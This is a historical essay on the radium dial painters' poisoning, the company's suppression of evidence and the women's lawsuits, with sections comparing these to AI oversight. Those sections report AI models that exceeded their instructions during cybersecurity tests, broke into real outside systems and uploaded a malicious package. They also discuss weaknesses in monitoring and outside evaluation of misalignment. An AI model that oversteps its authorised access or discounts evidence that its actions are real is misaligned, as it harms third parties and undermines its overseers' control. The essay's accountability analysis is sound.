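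The early tests showed that a woman had radium in her body, but not how much. The proportion of radon that people breathe out varies greatly. Martinez and colleagues cite a study of 30 people in which it ranged from 37 to 75 per cent. Most of the gamma rays come from radon's decay products, so the chest test misses the radon a patient has exhaled, and a reliable total also requires the breath test, which misses the radon that stays in the body. Even in 1929 and 1930, when the Public Health Service had better instruments, its gamma-ray test could give readings of almost 0.8 micrograms for people who had never worked with radium.

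Hughes also used a simpler test that von Sochocky had suggested. In a dark room, each of the five women blew on a screen of pure zinc sulfide, the same material that glowed in the paint. Observers looking through a microscope saw flashes where alpha particles hit the screen.

All this equipment, or something close to it, existed before Maggia fell ill. In 1915, Samuel Lind, a government chemist, had described his electroscope for measuring gases. Doctors did not test the dial painters sooner because they had no reason to suspect that radium was in their bodies.

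### Why nobody suspected it sooner

The dial painters' symptoms varied, which suggested unrelated illnesses to a doctor who had only one of them as a patient. One woman had a rotting jaw, another had anaemia, another had hip pain that a doctor might call rheumatism, and from 1926 some broke a thigh bone without any injury. Many of their former colleagues were well. DeVille and Steiner explain that the women had worked for different lengths of time and had pointed their brushes more or less often. Most of the early victims fell ill four to six years after they had stopped painting, when a doctor had little reason to ask about the job.

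The federal government also studied radium workers during these years, but it chose people who did not swallow radium. In January 1922 the Public Health Service began an 18-month study of the Bureau of Standards' radium staff. It examined 12 people, five of them for the whole period. The investigators expected harm from rays outside the body, so they took blood counts and attached dental X-ray film to different parts of the workers' bodies. The film showed that the forehead received a large dose, and the Bureau introduced protective measures at once. They also noticed that some tubes leaked radon, and they recommended electric fans.

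This was careful work, and it made the laboratory safer. The Bureau's staff handled a lot of radium, which made them a sensible choice for a study of rays, but they worked with sealed tubes and forceps. The investigators suspected that radiation harmed the marrow but, Coursey notes, they did not realise that radium would settle in bone. Their report came out in December 1923, 15 months after Maggia's death. If they had done the same blood counts in Orange, they might well have found the dial painters' anaemia.

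The most persuasive argument against radium as the cause was that other dial-painting plants seemed to have no cases. Even Raymond Berry, the lawyer for the five women, admitted in December 1927 that this counted against a link with the Orange plant. But some cases had been missed. Women elsewhere had fallen ill without learning why, and U.S. Radium had quietly settled with others. Still, New Jersey probably did have more early illness than other places, which Hoffman attributed to the mesothorium in its paint.

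### What the mesothorium explains

U.S. Radium began adding mesothorium in May 1919 because it was cheaper than radium-226. A gram of mesothorium is about 276 times as radioactive as a gram of radium-226. Its half-life is 5.75 years, compared with 1,600 years for radium-226, so the same number of atoms produces about 278 times as many decays per second. Mesothorium atoms are slightly heavier, so a gram contains fewer of them, which lowers the ratio to 276 (278 × 226/228).

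The ratio of 276 greatly overstates the difference in the women's exposure, so it explains less than it seems to about why those in Orange fell ill first. The women did not swallow equal weights of radium and mesothorium, because the company needed a certain brightness and measured out the ingredients by activity. Coursey's recipe calls for a milligram of radium "or its equivalent in mesothorium", which by that ratio is only 3.6 micrograms. Two women who swallowed equal amounts of the two paints would have started with roughly the same number of decays per second, and the mesothorium's activity would then have fallen faster.

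A smaller difference remains. ATSDR reports that, for the same activity, radium-228 is about 2.5 times as effective as radium-226 at causing bone cancer. Exhaled radon probably explains much of this. Radon and its decay products emit three of the first four alpha particles in radium-226's decay chain, so if a person exhales 37 to 75 per cent of the radon, an average of only 1.8 to 2.9 of the four are emitted inside the body. Radium-228's chain emits five alpha particles. It also includes a form of radon, but that form has a half-life of 55 seconds, so most of it decays before it can escape. Dividing five by 1.8 to 2.9 gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.8, which is close to ATSDR's figure, though this rough calculation ignores differences in energy and a delayed fifth particle from radium-226.

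For effects other than bone cancer, estimates of the ratio run from zero to six, so nobody can say exactly how much mesothorium contributed to the jaw disease and anaemia that doctors saw first, but Martland found that it predominated in the early cases. Mesothorium probably made the Orange paint a few times more harmful, and the women swallowed more of the paint because they constantly pointed their brushes with their lips when painting the paper dials.

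Hoffman's explanation was therefore partly right, but it made ordinary radium look safer than it was. The industry eventually stopped using mesothorium in dial paint. By the late 1920s and early 1930s, dial painters in Ottawa, Illinois, where the paint contained mainly radium-226, were showing symptoms too. Many plants banned lip-pointing from about 1925, and Martinez and colleagues find that workers took in much less radium after 1926.

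### Which AI harms would be noticed early

Doctors recognised radium poisoning where it caused a rare disease within a few years among people who lived close together. Sharpe points out that many of the workers walked to work, and that their physicians talked to one another and all knew Martland. Writing in the 1970s, he doubted that a modern town would notice as quickly. If AI follows the same pattern, people will first recognise the harms that quickly affect an identifiable group.

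The break-ins of 2026 fit this well. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The harm was immediate and had identifiable victims. Anthropic could also examine what its models had done, and it concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

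Similar cases at other companies also came to light much faster than those in Illinois. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's model had done the same in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). An AI developer in 2026 could hardly argue, as U.S. Radium did, that nobody else had seen the problem.

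The testers made a mistake similar to the Public Health Service's in 1922. They were watching what a model could do inside a simulated network, but the damage happened through a connection they did not know was open.

Deaths that families have linked to chatbots fit the prediction less well. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot from Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. They lived on opposite sides of the country and used different products, and suicide is common enough that no doctor would have noticed a cluster. The cases became known because the conversations survived and the families quoted them in lawsuits, which drew attention to the suspected link much as the cluster of illnesses had in Orange.

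Jaw necrosis was so unusual in healthy young women that a dozen cases from one factory were strong evidence of a shared cause. Suicide is not so rare, and a transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to someone who died by suicide, but not whether that person would have died anyway. To show that chatbots raise the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use them.

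Incident databases do not solve this problem. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public one, relies largely on news stories and other published reports, so somebody has to blame an AI system before a case can enter it. A similar database of radium injuries in 1922 would not have included Maggia, because her death certificate did not mention radium. Such a database is useful for finding repeated failures of a kind people already recognise, but the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists cover.

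Several AI harms would produce no early cluster of cases. If a chatbot's reassurance leads some users to see a doctor a few months late, slightly more people will die of ordinary cancers, spread over many hospitals. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or the gradual loss of a professional skill, has no clear date of onset. The victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and leaves a small security flaw in a program may cause a break-in years later that nobody traces back to it.

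The later cancers are the closest radium parallel. Sharpe counted 28 cancer deaths among the New Jersey workers between 1951 and 1960, only three from bone cancer and three from sinus cancer. Most of the others were from cancers that people also get without radium, so researchers could not attribute any single one of those deaths to it. They could still look for an excess, because they could list the women who had painted dials and trace what happened to them. Martinez and colleagues are now following 3,276 dial workers, all of whom started before 1950. For chatbot users, the closest equivalent to such a list is the developer's account records.

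## Who held the evidence, and how it was kept back

U.S. Radium also had records that outsiders needed. It knew who had painted dials in Orange, for how long, and what was in the paint. From June 1924, it had a report in which Harvard investigators blamed conditions in the plant for the workers' illness. The company kept this report from the public for about a year, while its officials told people who asked that the report cleared the plant.

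Much of the evidence for this comes from letters between Arthur Roeder, the company's president, and Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist. The letters entered the legal record when Drinker testified in November 1927. DeVille and Steiner found them in the papers of Raymond Berry, the dial painters' lawyer.

### The Drinker report

The company hired Cecil Drinker and his wife and colleague, Katherine Drinker, in 1924. *Radium Girls* (Lewis, 2026) describes the radioactive contamination they found on surfaces in the plant and on workers' faces, hands, dresses and even corsets. The Drinkers also found unusual blood in practically every worker. Because nearly all the workers were affected, the results counted against Roeder's later explanation to the press that the company had hired some women who were already in poor health.

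The Drinkers concluded that working conditions were almost certainly to blame. Roeder wrote to Cecil Drinker four times between 6 and 24 June 1924, and again the following April. He argued at different times that the report must be mistaken because other plants had no such trouble, that the evidence was circumstantial, and that publication had to wait because of pending lawsuits. The lawsuits had no bearing on whether the report was right, but he may have believed the first two objections, since even Berry found it hard to explain in 1927 why the other plants seemed to have no such trouble.

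What the company told other people is harder to excuse, because Roeder knew what the Drinkers had concluded, even if he honestly disagreed with them. Company officials told injured workers, lawyers, government investigators and the Consumers' League, which campaigned to protect workers, that the report exonerated the plant. DeVille and Steiner cite two letters that Roeder sent to Katherine Wiley of the League in January 1925. According to Lewis, the version that reached the New Jersey Department of Labor described every girl as being in "perfect condition".

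Alice Hamilton, a leading specialist in industrial disease and a colleague of the Drinkers at Harvard, wrote to them on 4 April 1925. DeVille and Steiner cite her letter as evidence of what the company was saying about the report. Cecil Drinker wrote to Roeder on 29 April, and the Drinkers decided to publish without permission. They had already asked the company to release the report, so Hamilton's letter may only have hastened the decision.

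Josiah Stryker, the company's lawyer, replied that he was "astonished". He argued that the company had commissioned the report because it expected lawsuits, and that it had expected the Drinkers to withhold the report if the evidence was damaging, though not to falsify their findings. Lewis writes that the company threatened legal action over publication. DeVille and Steiner describe Stryker's protest but mention no explicit threat to sue.

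In June, Roeder publicly denied any link between the women's work and their illness, two weeks after the company's chief chemist, Edwin Leman, had died of anaemia. He told reporters that fifty other factories did similar work and had never had a problem.

The Drinkers' article appeared in August 1925, 14 months after Roeder's first letter about it. By then Hoffman had publicly blamed the brushes, and Martland had found radium in two bodies. Earlier publication might have helped workers elsewhere more than those in Orange. Some plants that banned lip-pointing from about 1925 might have done so a year sooner if their managers had read the report.

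### What a client can withhold

Stryker and the Drinkers disagreed about whether a company that pays for an investigation may suppress it. Outside evaluators of AI now agree on publication terms with the developer. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, which is roughly what Stryker wanted. It used neither right, and METR published its criticism.

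Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the private version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

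A company can have good reasons to leave such examples out. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model could otherwise learn from them how to avoid being watched. U.S. Radium had no comparable reason for secrecy, because publishing the Drinker report could not have made the paint more dangerous.

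METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Its readers therefore know they are seeing only part of the evidence, whereas Wiley had only Roeder's account of what the Drinkers had found.

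This access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. The discrepancy is much smaller than the one between Roeder's favourable account of a report and its damning contents, but people who read only the public version could not have discovered it.

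### Frederick Flinn

Once it was clear that the Drinkers would not absolve the plant, U.S. Radium turned to Frederick Flinn, an assistant professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University. He had a doctorate but no medical degree. When the Consumers' League or other supporters of the women asked the company for information, it referred them to him.

Flinn also approached former workers himself. In December 1925 he wrote to Katherine Schaub, who later became one of the five women in Berry's lawsuit, and asked to examine her. He told her that nothing was wrong. He examined another of the five, Grace Fryer, and pronounced her healthy. Lewis reports that the colleague who agreed with him was a vice-president of U.S. Radium. DeVille and Steiner write that he invariably told the women he examined that the work had not harmed them. He assured some that they were healthier than he was.

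In December 1926 Flinn published a paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association concluding that dial painting was not an industrial hazard. He attributed the women's symptoms to congenital problems, syphilis, bacterial infections and other causes. Earlier that year, he had admitted to the Drinkers that radioactive material was involved in the illness. He may have changed his mind in the months between, but his published conclusion went against both that admission and Martland's measurements.

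Flinn continued to examine the women for the company during the lawsuit, and reported that they showed no radioactivity. A 1929 government survey and a letter from Berry describe faults in his method: he held his instrument two or three feet from the patient, or placed it with a table in the way. Martland had held his at 46 centimetres. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so the reading at two feet would be about 57 per cent of Martland's, and at three feet about 25 per cent. The drop would be somewhat smaller for radium spread through the skeleton, but the weakened signal would still have been easy to dismiss as background radiation.

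If a woman did not accept that she was well, Flinn could offer her money. He told a doctor at an orthopaedic hospital that he had settled cases in Connecticut and could have done the same in New Jersey if others had handled the matter better. The women he negotiated with were young and had no lawyers. Quiet settlements kept cases at other plants out of the newspapers, which helped the company argue that only Orange had a problem. Nobody knows how many women Flinn persuaded not to sue.

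Most of this account comes from Berry, the League and their correspondents, who opposed Flinn. But Flinn himself wrote the letter to Schaub and the 1926 paper, which the company could cite as scientific authority when it denied responsibility.

### Evidence the company did not control

Although U.S. Radium could withhold a report, its former workers' bodies still contained radium that others could measure. Martland could perform autopsies as county medical examiner, and he had an electroscope, so he did not need Roeder's records or permission. Hoffman worked for an insurer and could collect cases from outside the plant. Neither man depended on the company for a salary or for access to patients.

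The Consumers' League had no laboratory, but it kept asking questions and connected the women with people who could help them. It pressed the company to release the Drinker report, kept in touch with Hamilton and Hoffman, and eventually persuaded Berry to take the case. In a sworn statement in July 1927, Wiley also described how the company had directed her to Flinn.

Outside measurement still depended on people who had learned their skills in the radium business. Coursey reports that Elizabeth Hughes, who tested the five women's breath, had left the Bureau of Standards in 1920 to work as a physicist for the dial painters' employer. AI has a similar shortage of independent experts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Hughes's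 testimony and the Drinkers' decision to publish suggest that people with ties to a company can still give evidence against it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This objection is harder to answer, because an evaluator who loses access cannot do the next assessment, whereas the Drinkers already had their data when they fell out with Roeder.

Even a sound measurement was of little use to the women unless an expert would explain it in court. Berry struggled to find expert witnesses because many of the scientists and doctors who had helped uncover the disease refused to testify. DeVille and Steiner's examples include letters from Cecil Drinker and Martland. Companies usually know the specialists in their field and can pay them, while an injured worker's lawyer may not know whom to ask. Berry built up scientific files and experience, and other lawyers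 wrote to him for advice. But when he settled another dial painter's case in 1930, U.S. Radium made him agree to take no more radium suits.

### Who can measure an AI system

The events in Orange suggest that evidence held by a producer becomes usable when an outside body can take its own measurements. The clearest support from AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had run the tests itself, so it did not have to wait for the developer to disclose anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

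Outside scrutiny can also make a company recheck its own records. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those tests, which contained the fourth break-in, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

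In both radium and AI, how much outsiders can measure depends on where the evidence is. Anyone with access to a released model can test how it responds, much as Martland could test a patient's breath. But the record of what a model did inside a company usually stays on the company's computers. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an outside investigation of an attack in which about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The investigators had no evidence comparable to a radium worker's bones that they could examine without OpenAI's help, and they made major findings only after the company gave them more complete data.

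The strongest evidence against the radium prediction is that some AI developers publish damaging findings about themselves, which U.S. Radium never did. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins before any outsider reported them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's August risk report also revealed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off (reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

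Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already released an assessment of the company's models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an independent review by METR. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave access, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A company can disclose evidence and still play it down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody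 can develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot examine. The Drinkers' article met that test once it was published, because other doctors could compare its findings with their own patients.

### What the company knew

Historians of the dial painters stress that the industry concealed the danger. In 1935, a federal court found that the industry had not known of the danger between 1917 and 1920, when the worker in that case painted dials. Most of the evidence of concealment dates from 1924 onwards, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

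The company's scientists knew that radium could injure people from outside the body. Lewis writes that its chemists used lead screens, tongs and masks, and the company sent doctors literature on radium's "injurious effects". Hughes testified that Noah Dorsey, who ran the Bureau of Standards' radium section, had warned her of the hazards in 1919. She had seen the burns on his hands, and she thought the danger was common knowledge among people who had read the physicist Ernest Rutherford's book on radioactivity.

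These scientists may have protected themselves without thinking the paint was dangerous. By Coursey's recipe, a gram of luminous powder held about 25 to 33 micrograms of radium, so a chemist purifying a gram of radium was handling 30,000 to 40,000 times as much as that gram of powder contained. A lead screen made sense for the chemist but seemed unnecessary for the painter. Anyone who reasoned this way was ignoring what would happen if the painter swallowed the powder, and the popularity of drinking radium at the time encouraged the mistake. The masks are stronger evidence than the screens that somebody was worried about radium inside the body, because masks keep out dust but do not stop gamma rays. Lewis does not say when the chemists began to wear them.

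The company also had good reason to know that radium spread through its plant and stayed on people. The extraction buildings were so contaminated that nobody could measure small samples there, and Hughes worked in a separate laboratory 1.2 kilometres away. Sabin von Sochocky, the paint's inventor, had to correct his measurements for the radioactivity he was carrying himself. The company treated this as a measurement problem, and nobody seems to have asked what it meant for the staff's health.

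Von Sochocky is the most important witness against the finding of ignorance. In January 1928 Berry wrote to Hoffman that von Sochocky had admitted knowing that the women were being injured while they still worked at the plant. According to the letter, he had tried to correct the conditions, but others in the company had stopped him. If this is true, at least one senior person knew of the harm well before the Drinkers arrived. But the account is second-hand, von Sochocky had lost the presidency to Roeder in 1921, and he died before he could testify. He also seems to have been slow to recognise the danger to himself, since he learned only in 1925 how radioactive his breath was.

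A law protecting whistleblowers might have encouraged him to speak sooner. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. Amodei told critics that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Radium poisoning would not have qualified, because it killed dial painters one at a time, with 22 known deaths between 1922 and 1933. The law also protects only employees, so it would not have helped outside investigators like the Drinkers.

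The evidence of what U.S. Radium knew is much stronger from June 1924 onward. Roeder had the Drinkers' conclusions when he told the press that the work was harmless, and Flinn had privately accepted that radioactive material was involved before he published the opposite. The court's finding about 1917 to 1920 may well be right, but it cannot excuse these later statements. The company's motive is clear from Stryker's letter. It expected lawsuits and did not want to supply evidence for them. It also stood to gain from delay, even if it eventually lost the scientific argument, because injured people in New Jersey had only two years to sue.

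## What courts and compensation laws required of the injured

The two-year limit eventually barred the dial painters from suing in New Jersey, but most of them never reached a court. More than 800 women painted dials in Orange between 1917 and 1923, and DeVille and Steiner find that fewer than a dozen received any compensation. They draw part of their explanation from three legal sociologists, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat. An injury becomes a lawsuit only if the injured person recognises it as an injury, blames somebody for it and makes a demand. A dial painter who did all this still needed a lawyer and a legal claim that covered her disease, and she had to file before the deadline.

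### Learning the cause and finding a lawyer

Irene La Porte painted dials from May 1917 to December 1918 and for a few weeks in 1920. *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's ruling on her husband's lawsuit, describes her medical history. She was well until the autumn of 1927. By then she knew women with radium poisoning, feared she had it too, and put off going to the dentist. When she went, in the spring of 1928, he pulled a tooth and reassured her. A doctor then treated her for two years while she complained of pain in her face and jaw. Harrison Martland diagnosed radium poisoning on 15 October 1930. He also found typical radiation damage in X-rays of her jaw from 1925. She died in June 1931 of a bone tumour in the pelvis.

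La Porte had suspected the cause for three years before anyone confirmed it, and the evidence on film was five years old. A woman who had moved away from Orange might never have suspected radium.

Dial painters struggled to find lawyers even when they knew what had made them ill. Personal-injury lawyers usually took a share of the winnings and charged nothing if they lost, but they wanted the dial painters to pay in advance because they expected to spend heavily on experts and then lose. Katherine Schaub thought her diagnosis from Martland was perfect evidence for a lawsuit, but she searched for more than a year before a firm took her case. One attorney settled three cases in 1926, for $9,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and then took no more dial painters' cases. Later that year the Consumers' League persuaded Raymond Berry, a recent Harvard Law School graduate, to represent Schaub and four others.

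Women who sued could also lose their neighbours' goodwill. Ethel Metz, who sued in 1929, said that people criticised her because she was active and looked healthy. The company's lawyers hired detectives to question the families and friends of dial painters, and to watch claimants around the clock for weeks. One detective suggested secretly filming a woman to show a jury how easily she walked. The reports on Metz described her boyfriends, her parties and the conception of her son. These details were irrelevant to whether radium had made her ill, but they could have frightened her into a cheap settlement.

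### A list of nine diseases

New Jersey passed a workers' compensation law in 1911. Under such laws, an injured worker received fixed payments without having to prove that the employer was at fault. The employer could no longer avoid liability by arguing that the worker knew the risk, was careless, or was hurt by a colleague's mistake. But legislators designed the system for accidents, which have an obvious date and usually an obvious cause.

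In 1924 New Jersey extended the law to compensate workers for nine occupational diseases, set out in a closed list called a disease schedule: anthrax, caisson disease (which affects people who work in compressed air), and poisoning by lead, mercury, arsenic, phosphorus, benzene, wood alcohol or chrome. Sharpe writes that phosphorus poisoning was already compensable when inspectors looked for phosphorus in Orange in 1922, but DeVille and Steiner's account of the statutes suggests that it did not become compensable until 1924.

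Workers could win compensation if their disease was on the state's list. Jacob Rosen, the employee in *A. Fishman Hat Co. v. Rosen* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 1928), had mercury poisoning, which was listed. The state's compensation bureau awarded him compensation, and a county court upheld the award. A dial painter with a rotting jaw got nothing from the bureau, however strong her medical evidence, because her disease was not listed.

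After newspapers reported the dial painters' illness, the legislature added "mesothorium or radium necrosis" to the compensation law in March 1926. The amendment was not retroactive, so it did not help the women who were already ill. It also covered only necrosis, the death of bone, which doctors had first seen in the women's jaws. Martland pointed out that many workers would die of radium without any jaw disease, and their families would receive nothing. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 101* (1931), introduced that January, replaced "necrosis" with "poisoning" and became law the same year.

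The wider wording did not change the law's deadlines. The law, as printed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational-Disease Legislation in the United States, 1936* (1937), required the disability to begin within five months of the last exposure. The worker had to notify the employer within the same five months, unless the employer already knew, and file a claim within a year of the last exposure. These periods suited a disease like anthrax, which appears quickly, but most of the early radium victims fell ill four to six years after they stopped painting.

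Reformers blamed the closed list of diseases. John Andrews of the American Association for Labor Legislation, which lobbied for laws to protect workers, argued in 1927 that a law covering every occupational disease would have protected the women in Orange. Opponents feared that such a law would turn compensation into general health insurance. Officials who ran compensation systems disagreed, and in 1929 their association cited experience in four states to put the added cost at no more than about 1 per cent of insurance premiums.

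Andrews was probably right about cost and fairness, but general coverage alone would not have compensated the dial painters. Readers can check this for other states in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' collection of statutes.

| State law as of 1936 | Diseases covered | Main time condition | Pays a worker who falls ill five years after leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Ten named diseases, including radium poisoning | Disability within five months of last exposure; claim within one year | No |
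| New York | All occupational diseases | Worker contracted the disease within 12 months before disablement, unless still with the same employer | No |
| Connecticut | Any disease peculiar to the occupation | Claim within one year of first symptom and three years of leaving | No |
| Illinois | Any disease arising from the work, if the employer opted in | Disablement within one year of last exposure | No |

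Illinois allowed three years for diseases caused by silica and asbestos dust, so its legislators understood that some diseases develop slowly. They made no similar allowance for radium, although women in Ottawa, Illinois, had been showing symptoms for years.

Many states paid no compensation for occupational diseases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1925) counted 12 states, along with the federal government, that covered at least some of them. By 1936, 16 of the 46 states with compensation laws did.

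### The two-year limit and the Court of Chancery

Because the compensation law did not cover them, Berry's clients had to sue for damages under the common law, the rules built up through judges' decisions. On 18 May 1927 Berry filed suit for Schaub, Grace Fryer, Edna Hussman, Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice. McDonald and Larice were sisters of Amelia Maggia, the first dial painter to die.

Berry argued that U.S. Radium had failed in its duty to provide a safe workplace. He also argued that the paint was so dangerous that the company should pay for any injury it caused, even if the company had not been careless. A third claim, negligence, was weaker because he would have had to show that the company should have known of the danger when the women worked there.

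The company replied that the compensation law was an injured worker's only remedy, so a woman whose disease was not on the list could not sue either. Courts in some states accepted this argument, which left workers with unlisted diseases there without a remedy. New Jersey courts rejected it in other workers' cases in 1931 and 1933.

The company's main defence was the limitation period, the time within which a lawsuit must be filed. In New Jersey, an injured person had two years from when the cause of action "accrued", that is, when the right to sue arose. In a slow disease, that date was open to argument. Time's *Poison Paintbrush* reported that the two years ran from the start of the disease, but the company's lawyers counted from the last day of employment. By their count, Schaub and Fryer, who had left in 1920, lost the right to sue in 1922, and Hussman, who had left in 1922, lost it in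 1924. New Jersey had no discovery rule in the 1920s. Most courts would now apply some version of that rule, which starts the limitation period when the injured person learns of the injury or reasonably should have.

In *Freeman v. Conover* (1920), New Jersey's highest court had held that the time limit for suing applied in the ordinary courts even if the defendant had fraudulently hidden the wrong. But the state had a separate Court of Chancery, which could order a person not to use a legal right unfairly. If it forbade a defendant to rely on the time limit, the lawsuit would continue in the ordinary court as if the limit had not expired.

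The La Porte ruling describes other cases in which Chancery helped injured people who had missed the deadline to sue. In one, a railway company negotiated with an injured man until two days before the deadline, then offered $2,500 in answer to his demand for $10,000. He did not know about the deadline and missed it, and Chancery prevented the railway from benefiting from the delay it had caused. In another, the deadline passed before the injured person could identify the hit-and-run driver responsible.

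Berry took the five women's case to Chancery in late 1927. In a letter the following May, he admitted that he was staying out of the ordinary courts to avoid *Freeman v. Conover*. He would need to persuade the judge that the company had acted so unfairly that it should not be allowed to rely on the time limit for suing.

### The settlement of June 1928

The Chancery hearing began on 12 January 1928 and resumed in April. The company's lawyers then said an important witness had to leave town, and the court's next free date was 24 September. Some of the women weighed as little as 70 pounds, and doctors had given them about a year to live.

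The delay attracted far more attention than the lawsuit had. Newspapers nicknamed the plaintiffs the "Five Doomed Women", and the *New York World* called the postponement "one of the most damnable travesties of justice" it had ever seen. Schaub later wrote that people everywhere were asking why the women could not have their case heard. In early June the company agreed to settle.

Under the agreement of 11 June 1928, each of the five women received $10,000 plus $600 a year, paid quarterly. The company also paid $4,500 in legal costs and up to $7,500 for the women's past medical bills. Berry and his legal team received $15,000. The annual payments totaled $3,000 and would not last long if the women died as soon as their doctors predicted.

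Berry thought he would eventually have won. But he told Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease, that one or two appeals would have taken at least two more years, and his clients could not wait. If they died first, their families could expect less money. In the 1926 settlements, the largest payment had gone to a living woman, and the two smaller ones to the families of women who had died. A jury could see a living plaintiff's injuries and hear her describe the factory.

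For the company, $50,000 was a reasonable price for avoiding a ruling. If the judge had set the limitation period aside, other former dial painters could have used the same argument. If only 100 of them had won $10,000 each, the company would have owed $1 million. Each day of newspaper coverage could also lead more women to connect an illness with their old job, and more claims appeared after the five became famous.

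DeVille and Steiner use a distinction from the legal scholar Marc Galanter to explain the company's behaviour. An injured person usually sues once and needs the best result in that case. A company facing many similar suits can pay generously in a case it might lose, then fight one it expects to win and use the ruling against other claimants. Berry saw this at the time, and wrote to New York's chief medical examiner that the company was paying to "work itself into a better position in the future".

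The company was also concerned about Berry, whom other lawyers now consulted about radium cases. In 1930 it moved two other dial painters' suits from state to federal court because it feared that Berry would end up handling all of them together. That year it settled with his client Mae Canfield. It paid her $3,500, her husband $1,000 and Berry $4,000, on the condition that Berry take no part in any other case against the company, "directly or indirectly", and give no information to anyone who did.

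Canfield was pregnant, and Berry described the family as "poverty stricken". His most valuable witness, Sabin von Sochocky, had died in 1928. These were good reasons to accept the money for Canfield, but the condition hurt women who had no say in the agreement. Berry kept his promise and turned away lawyers who asked for advice. Katherine Wiley of the Consumers' League recalled in 1948 that other lawyers had tried to sue and failed because Berry had all the data and experience. The asbestos manufacturer Johns Manville obtained a similar promise in 1933 from a lawyer with 11 clients, and ten years passed before anyone brought another asbestos suit against it.

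### La Porte and the question of knowledge

Vincent La Porte sued U.S. Radium in May 1932 over his wife's illness and death. In January 1933 he asked the federal court to stop the company from relying on the limitation period. Berry had asked Chancery for the same kind of relief, which federal courts could also grant. Judge Phillip Forman ruled on 17 December 1935.

Forman calculated that Irene La Porte's time to sue had expired in 1922 at the latest, about five years before she had symptoms. Her husband therefore had to show that the company's unfair conduct had kept her from suing, and carelessness alone would not be enough. Forman treated this as a question of what the company and scientists had known between 1917 and 1920.

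The plaintiff had some evidence. Researchers had suggested as early as 1913 that radium might settle in bone, and others had described burns and deaths among people who worked with it. Factories in Europe used safer ways of painting dials. But his only expert witness, a Dr May, conceded that nothing in the scientific literature before 1924 indicated danger from dial painting. Much of that literature recommended radium as a medicine. Samuel Lind, a physicist and chemist who had designed a well-known electroscope, testified for the company that in 1920 he would have expected no harm. He had not accepted Martland's conclusions until 1929.

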